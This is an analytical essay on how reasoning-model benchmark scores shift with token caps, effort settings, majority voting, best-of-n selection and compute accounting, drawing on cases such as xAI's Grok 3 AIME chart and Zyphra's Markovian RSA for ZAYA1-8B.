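Because models differ in how much they write, which one ranks first can also depend on the token cap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B led OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS led all the others at 4,096. On a set of 500 contest problems, GPT-OSS scored highest at 4,096 tokens, with 71%, but on just the problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 87%. The first score measures how well a model does within the limit, and the second is meant to measure how well it reasons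 when it has enough tokens. The second is skewed toward easier problems, though, because models tend to finish those more often.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that, depending on the model and test, 3% to 19% of problems went from right to wrong as the cap rose, even when they looked only at finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking, which is doubtful because they always took the model's most likely next token and changed only the cap. An answer that is complete at 900 tokens should be identical under a cap of 1,024 or 4,096. Small numerical differences between runs are a likelier cause. Verma found that changing one component of the software that runs a model altered the model's output for 39% to 55% of prompts.

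### Six models at caps from 1K to 32K

Zeng and colleagues also ran six models on AIME 2025 and three other mathematics tests with a limit of 256K tokens, high enough to have almost no effect. They then simulated caps of 1K, 2K, 4K, 8K, 16K and 32K tokens by marking any answer longer than the cap as wrong and leaving the other grades unchanged. In the AIME results below, only the 256K column and the token averages come from real runs.

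| Model | Average tokens at 256K | 256K | 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan3 | 26,957 | 96.7% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8,332 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 30,755 | 90.0% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Step-Flash | 31,432 | 90.0% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 16,463 | 86.7% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
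| GLM-Air | 22,320 | 86.7% | 83.3% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Gemini-3-Flash lost the least, scoring the same at 16K as at 256K. Qwen-3.6-Plus fell from 27 correct answers to 17 at 32K and to 3 at 16K. The gap between the best and worst of the six models grew from at most three problems without a tight cap to 25 at 16K.

Every column in the simulation uses the same attempts, so luck cannot explain a difference between two caps. Each row in effect records how long the model's correct answers were. A simulated curve can never fall as the cap rises, because a larger cap only lets more of the finished answers count, so the simulation cannot show whether extra thinking ever lowers accuracy.

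A real cap could also give higher scores than the simulation. When Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with a real cap of 2,048 tokens, its AIME answers averaged exactly that length, so nearly all of them must have reached the cap. The model still scored 10%, so some of the cut-off texts must already have contained the right answer. The simulation would have counted all of those texts as wrong. Budget forcing might have produced a few more correct answers by making the model guess.

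Gemini's advantage also does not hold at every cap. Across all 1,288 questions in the four tests, it scored 90.4% at 16K, while Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 55.9%. At 1K, Gemini scored 6.9% and Step-Flash scored 25.8%, even though Step-Flash wrote almost three times as much as Gemini on average when the cap was not tight. Step-Flash evidently wrote many short answers and some very long ones, which an average does not show. Only 30 of the questions come from AIME, so these combined scores mostly reflect easier problems.

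### A curve across effort settings

Zeng and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AIME 2025 at several effort settings, instructing it to think for at most 2,048 tokens.

| Effort setting | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,074 | 80.0% |
| None specified | 1,211 | 76.7% |
| High | 1,365 | 56.7% |
| Extra high | 1,445 | 56.7% |
| Max | 1,556 | 43.3% |

The token limit probably explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower at higher effort settings. The paper describes the limit as an instruction, but it seems to have been a hard stop for some models. With the limit at 2,048 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens and scored 10%. It scored 80% when the team raised the limit to about 8,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's averages also fit a hard stop. If all its wrong answers had ended at 2,048 tokens, its correct ones would have averaged between about 830 and 990 tokens at every setting.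 Higher effort would then have lowered the score by pushing more answers past the limit.

The grading may also be wrong. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% on MMLU, which has four options per question, while GPT-5.5 scored 94%. A strong model is unlikely to do worse than random guessing, so the software probably failed to read many of its answers. Because of both problems, the curve is weak evidence about whether more effort helps GPT-5.6 Sol on AIME.

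Other effort curves have different shapes. In ARC Prize's results, the released o3 scored 12 points higher at medium effort than at low. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found no gain from low to high effort for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series. It tested basic tasks such as adding and sorting numbers, where extra thought has little room to help, so the flat curve does not predict how the same settings would affect scores on contest problems.

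Even a generous token limit can distort the top of an effort curve. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning about a single move. It reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing its answer, and raising the limit did not help because the reasoning grew to fill it. The researchers ran it at medium effort instead, where it beat two rival models at high effort.

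## Grok 3's AIME chart: one attempt against sixty-four

Letting a model think longer uses more compute on a problem, and so does running it many times and combining the answers. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in which its own models had the advantage of the second method and a competitor did not.

xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reports a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 for Grok 3 (Think), the reasoning version of the company's new model. The score is labeled cons@64, which means it comes from a majority vote among 64 attempts at each problem. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) puts the single-attempt score at 77.3%. The competitor was o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort.

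| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Grok 3 ranks first, Grok 3 mini second and o3-mini-high last by each model's highest score, but the order reverses when each model gets one attempt. Tech Edition (2025) adds that Grok 3's single-attempt score was slightly below that of o1 at medium effort, although xAI was marketing Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI".

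An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the accusation completely wrong. "We just used the same method you guys used," he replied, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. He also argued that OpenAI had published misleading charts. Tech Edition responds that those charts mainly compared OpenAI's models with each other.

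Babuschkin was partly right. The o1 announcement does contain a chart with solid bars for one attempt and shaded extensions for a vote among 64 attempts. But OpenAI listed both AIME 2024 scores for all three of its models. The vote raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, o1-preview from 44.6% to 56.7%, and o1 from 74.4% to 83.3%. Readers could compare the models on both scores, which xAI's chart did not allow for o3-mini-high.

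OpenAI's comparison with people was more open to criticism. OpenAI announced that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME. That rank corresponds to 13.9 points out of 15, which o1 reached when a scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem. Students take the exam only once, and with one attempt at each problem o1 averaged 11.1.

The rest of xAI's announcement is harder to interpret because the text doesn't give the number of attempts behind Grok 3's 79.4% on LiveCodeBench or Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on AIME 2024. Majority voting is hard to apply to programs, so the LiveCodeBench score may come from a different method than the AIME 2025 score in the sentence before it.

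### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time. Whether a vote over 64 attempts picks the right answer depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one gets about three or fewer, so the vote almost certainly succeeds. If a single wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, perhaps because the problem contains a trap, it gets about 32 votes and usually wins.

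| Score on the problem | Wrong answers scattered | One wrong answer 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| avg@64 | 40% | 40% |
| pass@64 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| cons@64 | nearly 100% | about 20% |

The 20% comes from the difference between the two vote counts. Each attempt adds one to the right answer's lead with probability 0.4, subtracts one with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After 64 attempts the right answer is behind by 6.4 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, so it still finishes ahead by chance about one time in five.

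More attempts make this worse. The expected deficit grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The right answer wins less than 5% of the time with 256 attempts and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

As the number of attempts grows, cons@k approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated this limit for eleven open models, using at least 80 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 74.4% per attempt, and its estimated limit was 90.0%, or 27 of 30 problems.

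The gain came from the 27 problems that the vote got right. Single attempts at these succeeded 82% of the time, and voting raised that to 100%. One of them had only 17 correct attempts out of 85, but the vote still got it right because no wrong answer was as common. On the other three problems, the model was right 14, 3 and 0 times out of 85, and the vote got all three wrong. This loss was tiny compared with the gain because the model rarely solved those problems.

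Another model in the study, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, solved two problems about equally often, but the vote succeeded on only one of them. It was right in 48 of 160 attempts on that problem. On the other it was right in 45 of 160, but its most common answer was 60671. AIME answers cannot exceed 999, so the vote might have picked the correct answer if a program had discarded impossible answers before counting.

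The same data show how far apart pass@k and cons@k can be. On one problem, GPT-OSS-20B was right in 3 of its 85 attempts. Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator gives its pass@64, with n = 85 attempts and c = 3 correct ones:

pass@64 ≈ 1 − C(82, 64) / C(85, 64) = 1 − (21 × 20 × 19) / (85 × 84 × 83) ≈ 98.7%

The fraction is the chance that all three correct attempts are among the 21 left out when 64 are chosen at random. On this problem, the model's average score is 3.5% and its pass@64 is almost 99%, but a vote over enough attempts gives the wrong answer.

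Voting also tends to help less on multiple-choice tests, because wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are few options. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, OpenAI reports that voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0% but slightly lowered its score on the biology questions.

### Guessing the missing score

o3-mini-high's single-attempt score of 86.6% isn't enough to work out its score with voting, because the gain from voting varies by model. Among the eleven models that Komiyama and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, it ranged from 4.2 to 23.0 points.

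| Model | Average of single attempts | Limit of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% |

Three of these models are nearly tied with one attempt, but GPT-OSS-20B is ten points ahead of the other two with voting. Phi-4-reasoning is ten points behind Qwen3-14B with one attempt and three points ahead with voting. A model can be less accurate on each attempt and still have the correct answer as its most common answer on more problems.

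The nearest match for o3-mini-high is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which started at 85.8% and gained 4.2 points from voting. A similar gain would have taken o3-mini-high to about 91%, within one problem of Grok 3's 93.3%. This is only a rough guess from a different model, but it suggests that Grok 3's lead would have looked smaller if the chart had used voting for both models, though Grok 3 may still have been ahead.

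X user Teortaxes tried to settle the dispute with a chart that showed nearly every model at cons@64. The blog Kowatek, which reposted TechCrunch's report on the dispute, quotes his opinion that Grok looked good on it. He also thought that o3-mini-high's "pass@1" deserved more scrutiny. Pass@1 means one attempt, but that attempt can be very long at a high effort setting. AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the broader criticism that none of the charts showed how much compute or money each model had needed for its best score.

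### Who pays for the other 63 attempts

A tester can calculate avg@64 and cons@64 from the same 1,920 answers, 64 for each of 30 problems, so measuring either score takes the same compute. But a user needs 64 attempts per problem to get the majority vote that cons@64 scores, while avg@64 estimates the accuracy of a single attempt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the vote uses 640,000 tokens per problem instead of 10,000.

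Grok 3's two scores would be almost two tenfold steps apart on a chart with total tokens on a logarithmic axis. The vote used 64 times the tokens and added 16 points, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The same calculation for o1 on AIME 2024 gives about 5 points per tenfold increase.

Voting among far fewer than 64 attempts can also give most of that gain. Komiyama and colleagues tested six combinations of model and AIME year and found that voting among five attempts gave roughly half to nine-tenths of the improvement that unlimited voting would give. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, averaged 78.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and reached 88.1% by voting among five, against a limit of 90.0%.

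Their main proposal reduces compute further by varying the number of attempts. After each attempt, the software estimates the odds that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops when the odds pass a chosen threshold or when it reaches 100 attempts. It may stop after three attempts if the answers agree, but it continues if they conflict. On a set of 500 contest mathematics problems, this method needed an average of 3 attempts to match a fixed vote of 10, and about 10 to match a fixed vote of 100. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of attempts, because it stops early mostly on easy problems, where attempts are short.

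A company that sells a model by the token has less reason to limit the number of attempts. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which nine sellers, each with a different small model, chose how many attempts to make at grade-school mathematics questions. A scoring model then picked the answer. When customers paid for all the tokens, the market settled at 16 attempts per question. When an auction rewarded sellers for accuracy relative to cost, the winning seller made two attempts. The result depends on assumed values for accuracy and profit margins, but it shows why a customer might want to know how many attempts are behind an advertised score.

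### Voting or a scoring model

Majority voting is one of several ways to choose among attempts. A fair comparison gives every method the same attempts, so that neither luck nor token use can explain the difference. Artola Velasco and colleagues compared voting and best-of-n this way on AIME, using from 1 to 64 attempts. Both methods therefore used the same number of tokens at each size. Best-of-n also ran a scoring model, which added only about 1% to the running time, though a bigger one would add more.

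Komiyama and colleagues made a similar comparison with reasoning models and more methods, each picking from the same five attempts. The scoring model in the table has 70 billion parameters, and the judge is the model that wrote the attempts.

| How the answer was chosen | GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.2% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
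| By the model's confidence in its tokens | 81.7% | 63.1% | 87.5% |
| By a scoring model | 85.4% | 70.4% | 89.4% |
| By the model as its own judge | 85.4% | 72.9% | 88.1% |
| By majority vote | 88.1% | 76.7% | 88.8% |
| By a perfect selector (pass@5) | 91.3% | 85.0% | 92.7% |

Voting did best among the practical methods for the first two models. For Qwen3-30B, the scoring model came out slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error. None of the methods matched the perfect selector. Phi-4-reasoning's score on the same set of answers ranges from 63% to 85% depending on how the answer is picked, and "best-of-5" could refer to any of the rows.

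OpenAI reported that o1 scored 83% with a vote of 64 attempts and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000. These results seem to favour scoring models, but the scorer also had about 16 times as many attempts to choose from. More votes alone would probably not have closed the gap, because a vote usually gets close to its limit within several dozen attempts, after which only problems with two nearly tied answers can change. OpenAI published neither a vote of 1,000 nor a scorer's choice from 64, either of which would have separated the effect of the scorer from that of the extra attempts.

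Simple voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same statement rarely share the same text, so choosing among them requires reading them. MathArena's tests on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) used best-of-32, which selects one of 32 proofs for grading. Automatic grading of proofs was not yet good enough, so Balunovic and colleagues had two people grade each solution independently, with credit for partial progress. They report that the top models earned slightly less than 40% of the points.

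One best-of-n selection can also be applied on top of another. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes MathArena's results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "in a best-of-4 setting", in which the model solved one of the problems. MathArena normally collects four responses to each problem, so best-of-4 here seems to mean the highest of four human grades. The graders know the correct solution, so they in effect pick the best proof without error, which makes the figure a kind of pass@4. If each of the four proofs was itself the best of 32, the model wrote 128 proofs for that one result.

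### Curves that cross

A ranking can also reverse as the number of attempts grows, even when both models get the same number. One such reversal started a debate about what reasoning training does to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, the method that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The paper calls the model before this training the base model. In mathematics, the base model had only been trained to predict text, but in programming it had already learned to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model.

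The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models passed them on pass@k with tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead and ended up behind. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two.

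| Attempts | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

The trained model is far better with only a few attempts. The base model has some chance of solving every problem, so its curve keeps rising after the trained model's curve levels off.

Yue and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 contest problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

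| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose about 3 points and pass@256 fell more than 4. Stopping training earlier would have avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

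The team concludes that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. The problems each version solved support this view. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one the base model missed.

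The AIME result depends on four problems, and the team's pass@k calculation makes the right end of the curve especially noisy. They set the number of attempts, n, to the largest k on the chart, which was 1,024 for AIME. At smaller k, the estimator averages over many possible selections from those attempts. At k = n there is only one selection, so each problem counts as 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. A single lucky answer then raises the AIME score by 3.3 points, in the part of the chart where the base model is supposed to lead.

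Lucky answers are a concern on AIME with this many attempts. Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, not counting a seventh that was too unclear to judge. The trained model had at least one for four of six. Guessing therefore explains some of both models' successes, but not most of the hard problems the base model solved. The curves also crossed in the programming results, which are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

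Some of the team's own results don't clearly support the claim that base models always score higher once k is large enough. They trained the same Qwen model with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and measured pass@256 on the 821 test problems. Three of the trained versions scored between 69.2% and 69.7%, level with or slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On the 500 contest problems, all six beat the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These curves had not crossed by k = 256, though they might at a larger k.

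*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning from expert discussions, reports a different pattern. Its trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed clearly ahead of their base models as k rose, which the paper interprets as a sign of new reasoning ability. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap narrowed. But the curves stop at 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues mostly saw base models take the lead at tens or hundreds of attempts, so a wide gap at 16 does not contradict them. In the invented example above, the trained model is far ahead at 8 attempts but slightly behind at 32.

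The cause of the narrowing is also unsettled. Trained models give less varied answers, so they have fewer chances to find an unusual solution. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Generating 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 also helped a little. The researchers did not test whether much longer or larger training runs would change the result. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the largest reasoning models.

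By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. Those solutions could include approaches that the smaller model was unlikely to find by itself.

The base model's lead at 256 or 1,024 attempts has little practical value for someone choosing a model for a test like AIME, because there is no test suite to pick out the rare correct attempt, as there is for programs. Yue and colleagues use pass@k only to look for the limits of what a model can produce, and regard voting and best-of-n as the measures of practical performance.

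## ZAYA1-8B: counting every token a multi-attempt method writes

A majority vote uses only the final answers of a model's attempts. In May 2026 the San Francisco company Zyphra published a small model, ZAYA1-8B, and a method that also reuses some of the reasoning behind the answers. Washbourne and colleagues call the method Markovian RSA. It improves the model's contest scores, but with it the model writes hundreds of thousands of tokens per problem.

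### How Markovian RSA works

RSA stands for Recursive Self-Aggregation, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly reads a few of its own solutions and writes a better one. "Markovian" means that only a short piece of text passes from one round to the next. With Zyphra's usual settings, the method has four steps:

1. The model makes 16 separate attempts at the problem, each under a token cap.
2. The software keeps the last 4,000 tokens of each attempt's reasoning, called the tail, and drops the rest.
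3. The model makes 16 new attempts. For each one, the software picks four tails at random and adds them to the problem, with a request to consider these candidates and produce the best solution.
4. The software cuts the new attempts down to their tails and repeats step 3 once. The answers from this last round are the result.

That makes three stages of 16 attempts, or 48 in all. Zyphra labels its settings by cap and tail, so "40K/4K" means each attempt can run to 40,000 tokens and passes on its last 4,000.

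A new attempt can reuse a useful step from a tail even if that tail never reached an answer. The method also works for programs, which are hard to choose between by voting. On LiveCodeBench, it raised ZAYA1-8B's score from 65.0% to 69.2%, and a variant that carries forward the finished answer when there is one reached 71.1%.

The tails keep the prompts short. Four complete attempts could fill 160,000 tokens, while four tails fill at most 16,000. With tails of 8,000 tokens instead of 4,000, scores were about a point lower on AIME 2025 and slightly lower on HMMT.

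Zyphra also trained ZAYA1-8B to work from the tails of earlier solutions. The team showed each stronger model several tails from its own stored solutions and used the new solution it wrote as a training example. Later, reinforcement learning rewarded ZAYA1-8B for answering correctly after reading such tails, including some of its own. Washbourne and colleagues saw weaker gains in models without this training, but they note that those comparisons were not fully controlled.

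### What 48 attempts add to one

| Setting | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| Markovian RSA, 8K/4K | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Markovian RSA, 16K/4K | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| Markovian RSA, 40K/4K | 91.9% | 89.6% |

The best setting scores 3.6 points higher than a single attempt on AIME and 6.9 points higher on HMMT, or about one and two more problems out of 30. It generated about 740,000 tokens per problem. The 16K/4K setting, which Zyphra recommends as the lower-compute default, generated about 440,000. It achieves most of the gain on HMMT but adds only half a point on AIME.

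At 8K/4K, the whole procedure does worse than one ordinary attempt. The cap probably stops many attempts too early, and two rounds of reading tails do not make up for it.

All these scores are averages over the last round's answers, with no final vote or selector. A user who wants one answer could therefore make a single attempt in the last round and expect the same accuracy. The other 15 attempts only make the measurement less noisy, as extra attempts do for avg@k. They reduce the noise less than independent attempts would, because they all build on the same 16 first-round attempts. If most of those share a mistake, the final answers may share it too.

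A plain vote among 48 attempts might have done as well as Markovian RSA on AIME, but Zyphra's comparison of settings doesn't include one. Komiyama and colleagues tested eleven models on AIME 2025, and unlimited voting raised each model's score by at least 4.2 points, more than ZAYA1-8B gained from Markovian RSA. ZAYA1-8B is a different model with little room left to improve, so this doesn't show that voting is better.

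There is some evidence that reading other attempts helps. When each new attempt saw only the tail of its own predecessor, under an 8,000-token cap, the model scored 82.1% on AIME and 75.0% on HMMT. Showing it the tails of four different attempts raised those scores by 4.4 and 5.8 points, even with two rounds instead of four.

### The formula for total generated tokens

Washbourne and colleagues count the tokens for a problem by adding up everything the model writes:

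total generated tokens = Σ (n_s × ḡ_s), summed over the stages s

Here n_s is the number of attempts (the report calls them workers) in stage s, and ḡ_s is their average length. If the total at the 40K/4K setting includes all 48 attempts, they average about 15,400 tokens each, since 3 × 16 × 15,400 is roughly 740,000. If every attempt had reached its 40K cap, the total would have been 1.92 million.

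It is easy to leave the number of attempts out of such a sum. The caption of Zyphra's accuracy-versus-tokens chart describes the axis as total tokens per problem, but the formula there, Σ ḡ_s, omits n_s and so adds up the length of only one average attempt from each stage. For the 40K/4K setting, the formula gives about 46,000 tokens instead of 740,000, so the caption's description and formula cannot both be right. The numbers on the axis show which one it follows, because the total runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens and the formula's per-worker sum only to tens of thousands.

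Dividing by 16 matters little when comparing the settings with each other, because they all use 16 attempts per stage and every point moves by the same factor. But it greatly understates how many tokens the method writes compared with a single attempt. On the per-worker axis, Markovian RSA would appear to use 2.3 times as many tokens as a single attempt of 20,000 tokens, when it actually wrote 37 times as many.

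Even the correct total excludes the tokens the model reads, which include the problem, the instructions and the copied tails. The 32 attempts in the last two stages each start from up to 16,000 tokens of tails, for a total of up to 512,000. At the 16K/4K setting, the model may read more than the 440,000 tokens it writes.

The largest total comes from Apex Shortlist, a set of much harder contest problems. The finished ZAYA1-8B scores 32.2% there with one attempt.

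| Aggregation rounds | Attempts per stage | Token cap | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8,000 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 16 | 16,000 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 32 | 32,000 | 51.8% |

The last setting makes 288 attempts over nine stages and writes about 5.5 million tokens per problem. Zyphra treats it as a test of the model's limits and does not recommend it for ordinary use. The gain of almost 20 points is far larger than on AIME, where the model already solved most problems by itself. Because the rows differ in several respects, they do not show whether the extra rounds, the extra attempts or the longer cap accounts for most of the gain.

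### From tokens to operations

A larger model uses more computation per token, so token totals alone can't show which of two models used more computation. Their computation can be compared by counting two operations per active parameter for each token.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, is a useful comparison because DeepSeek published its token use. The model card, which Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page reproduces, gives an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000 for the previous version. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, but the update used nearly twice as many tokens. NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025) repeats the 23,000 figure and lists 37 billion active parameters, the same as the original model.

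- ZAYA1-8B with Markovian RSA: 2 × 0.7 billion × 740,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁵ operations
- DeepSeek-R1-0528, one attempt: 2 × 37 billion × 23,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations

ZAYA1-8B writes 32 times as many tokens as the other model but uses about 40% fewer operations, so their order on the compute axis reverses when the axis measures operations instead of tokens. ZAYA1-8B also scores higher on AIME, 91.9% against 87.5%.

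That lead is too small to rely on. A model processes the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, with roughly the same arithmetic for each. Reading 512,000 tokens of tails would add about 0.7 × 10¹⁵ operations to ZAYA1-8B's total, bringing it to just over 1.7 × 10¹⁵. DeepSeek-R1-0528 reads only the problem, so its total hardly changes, and the two models are tied once reading is counted.

The rule also leaves out attention, which relates each new token to all the earlier ones. ZAYA1-8B has 40 layers, each with 8 attention heads of size 128, and attention takes about four operations per earlier token for each number in those heads. With 8,000 earlier tokens, that comes to 4 × 8,000 × 8 × 128 × 40, or 1.3 billion operations per new token. The weights account for 1.4 billion, so attention nearly doubles the total. An attempt that begins with 16,000 tokens of tails needs even more. A fair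 correction would also have to include attention for DeepSeek-R1-0528. The calculation supports the conclusion that the two runs take broadly similar amounts of arithmetic, although a token axis would place them 32-fold apart.

A single attempt by ZAYA1-8B takes much less computation than either. In one of its comparisons, Zyphra allowed single attempts 40,000 tokens. An attempt that used all of them would take about 0.06 × 10¹⁵ operations by the simple rule, a thirtieth of the figure for DeepSeek-R1-0528, and ZAYA1-8B's single-attempt score of 88.3% is slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528's. If the average single attempt uses at most 40,000 tokens, Markovian RSA writes at least 18 times as many tokens and gains at most about 3 points on AIME per tenfold increase. Grok 3's vote gained about 9 points per tenfold increase, though from a lower starting score.

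Reading adds proportionally less on a dollar axis than on an operations axis, because sellers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) counts the two separately and lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, writing 740,000 tokens would cost $1.18 and reading 512,000 would cost $0.20, so the reading would add 17% to the bill, compared with about 70% to the operations.

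Other methods read so many tokens that the reading adds noticeably to their cost. Si and colleagues tested SpecReason, in which a small model drafts each step of a solution and a larger one grades it. With GPT-4.1-mini as the larger model, SpecReason cost 0.099 cents per grade-school problem, while GPT-4.1-mini alone cost 0.029 cents and scored slightly higher. SpecReason is meant to save money, but the larger model has to reread the solution so far at every step.

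### Elapsed time and total work

Parallel attempts take only as long as the slowest one, so a method can write far more tokens than a single attempt and still finish sooner. Suppose every attempt at the 40K/4K setting writes 100 tokens a second and reaches the average length of 15,400 tokens. Each stage then takes about two and a half minutes, and all three take under eight. Writing the same 740,000 tokens one after another would take about two hours.

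Stages last longer than this average suggests, because the next round has to wait for the slowest attempt. If one attempt in each stage ran to the full 40,000 tokens, the procedure would take 20 minutes. At the same speed, a single attempt of 23,000 tokens would take about four minutes.

Washbourne and colleagues report one timing measurement, in which a light setting, with 8 attempts per stage and an 8K cap, took about 0.4 times as long as one long attempt on the same system. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and several attempts can share that work. The team says the ratio depends on its software and hardware.

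The faster result may also be less accurate. The 16-attempt version of this setting scored below a single attempt on both contests, and the timed version made only half as many attempts. On a busy server, parallel attempts also take capacity from other users. Elapsed time is how long one user waits, but the number of problems the server can handle in a day depends on total work.

### ZAYA1-8B against its rivals

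Zyphra compares ZAYA1-8B with five larger models in a table that lists parameters and scores but no token counts. The version below adds the counts DeepSeek has published.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2025 | Tokens | HMMT February 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B, one attempt | 0.7 billion | 88.3% | – | 82.7% | – |
| ZAYA1-8B, Markovian RSA | 0.7 billion | 91.9% | 740,000 | 89.6% | 740,000 |
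| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37 billion | 87.5% | 23,000 | 79.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 88.0% | – | 82.5% | – |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 22 billion | 92.3% | – | 83.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 93.1% | 16,000 | 92.5% | 19,000 |
| GPT-5 High | undisclosed | 94.6% | 13,000 | 88.3% | 16,000 |

Zyphra took the rivals' scores in this table from other developers' publications and did not run the models itself. The scores for DeepSeek-R1-0528, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B-Thinking come from a model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 come from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), so three of the five rivals' scores come from a competitor's publication. Test conditions also differed, as DeepSeek capped R1-0528 at 64,000 tokens while Qwen allowed 81,920 on reasoning tests.

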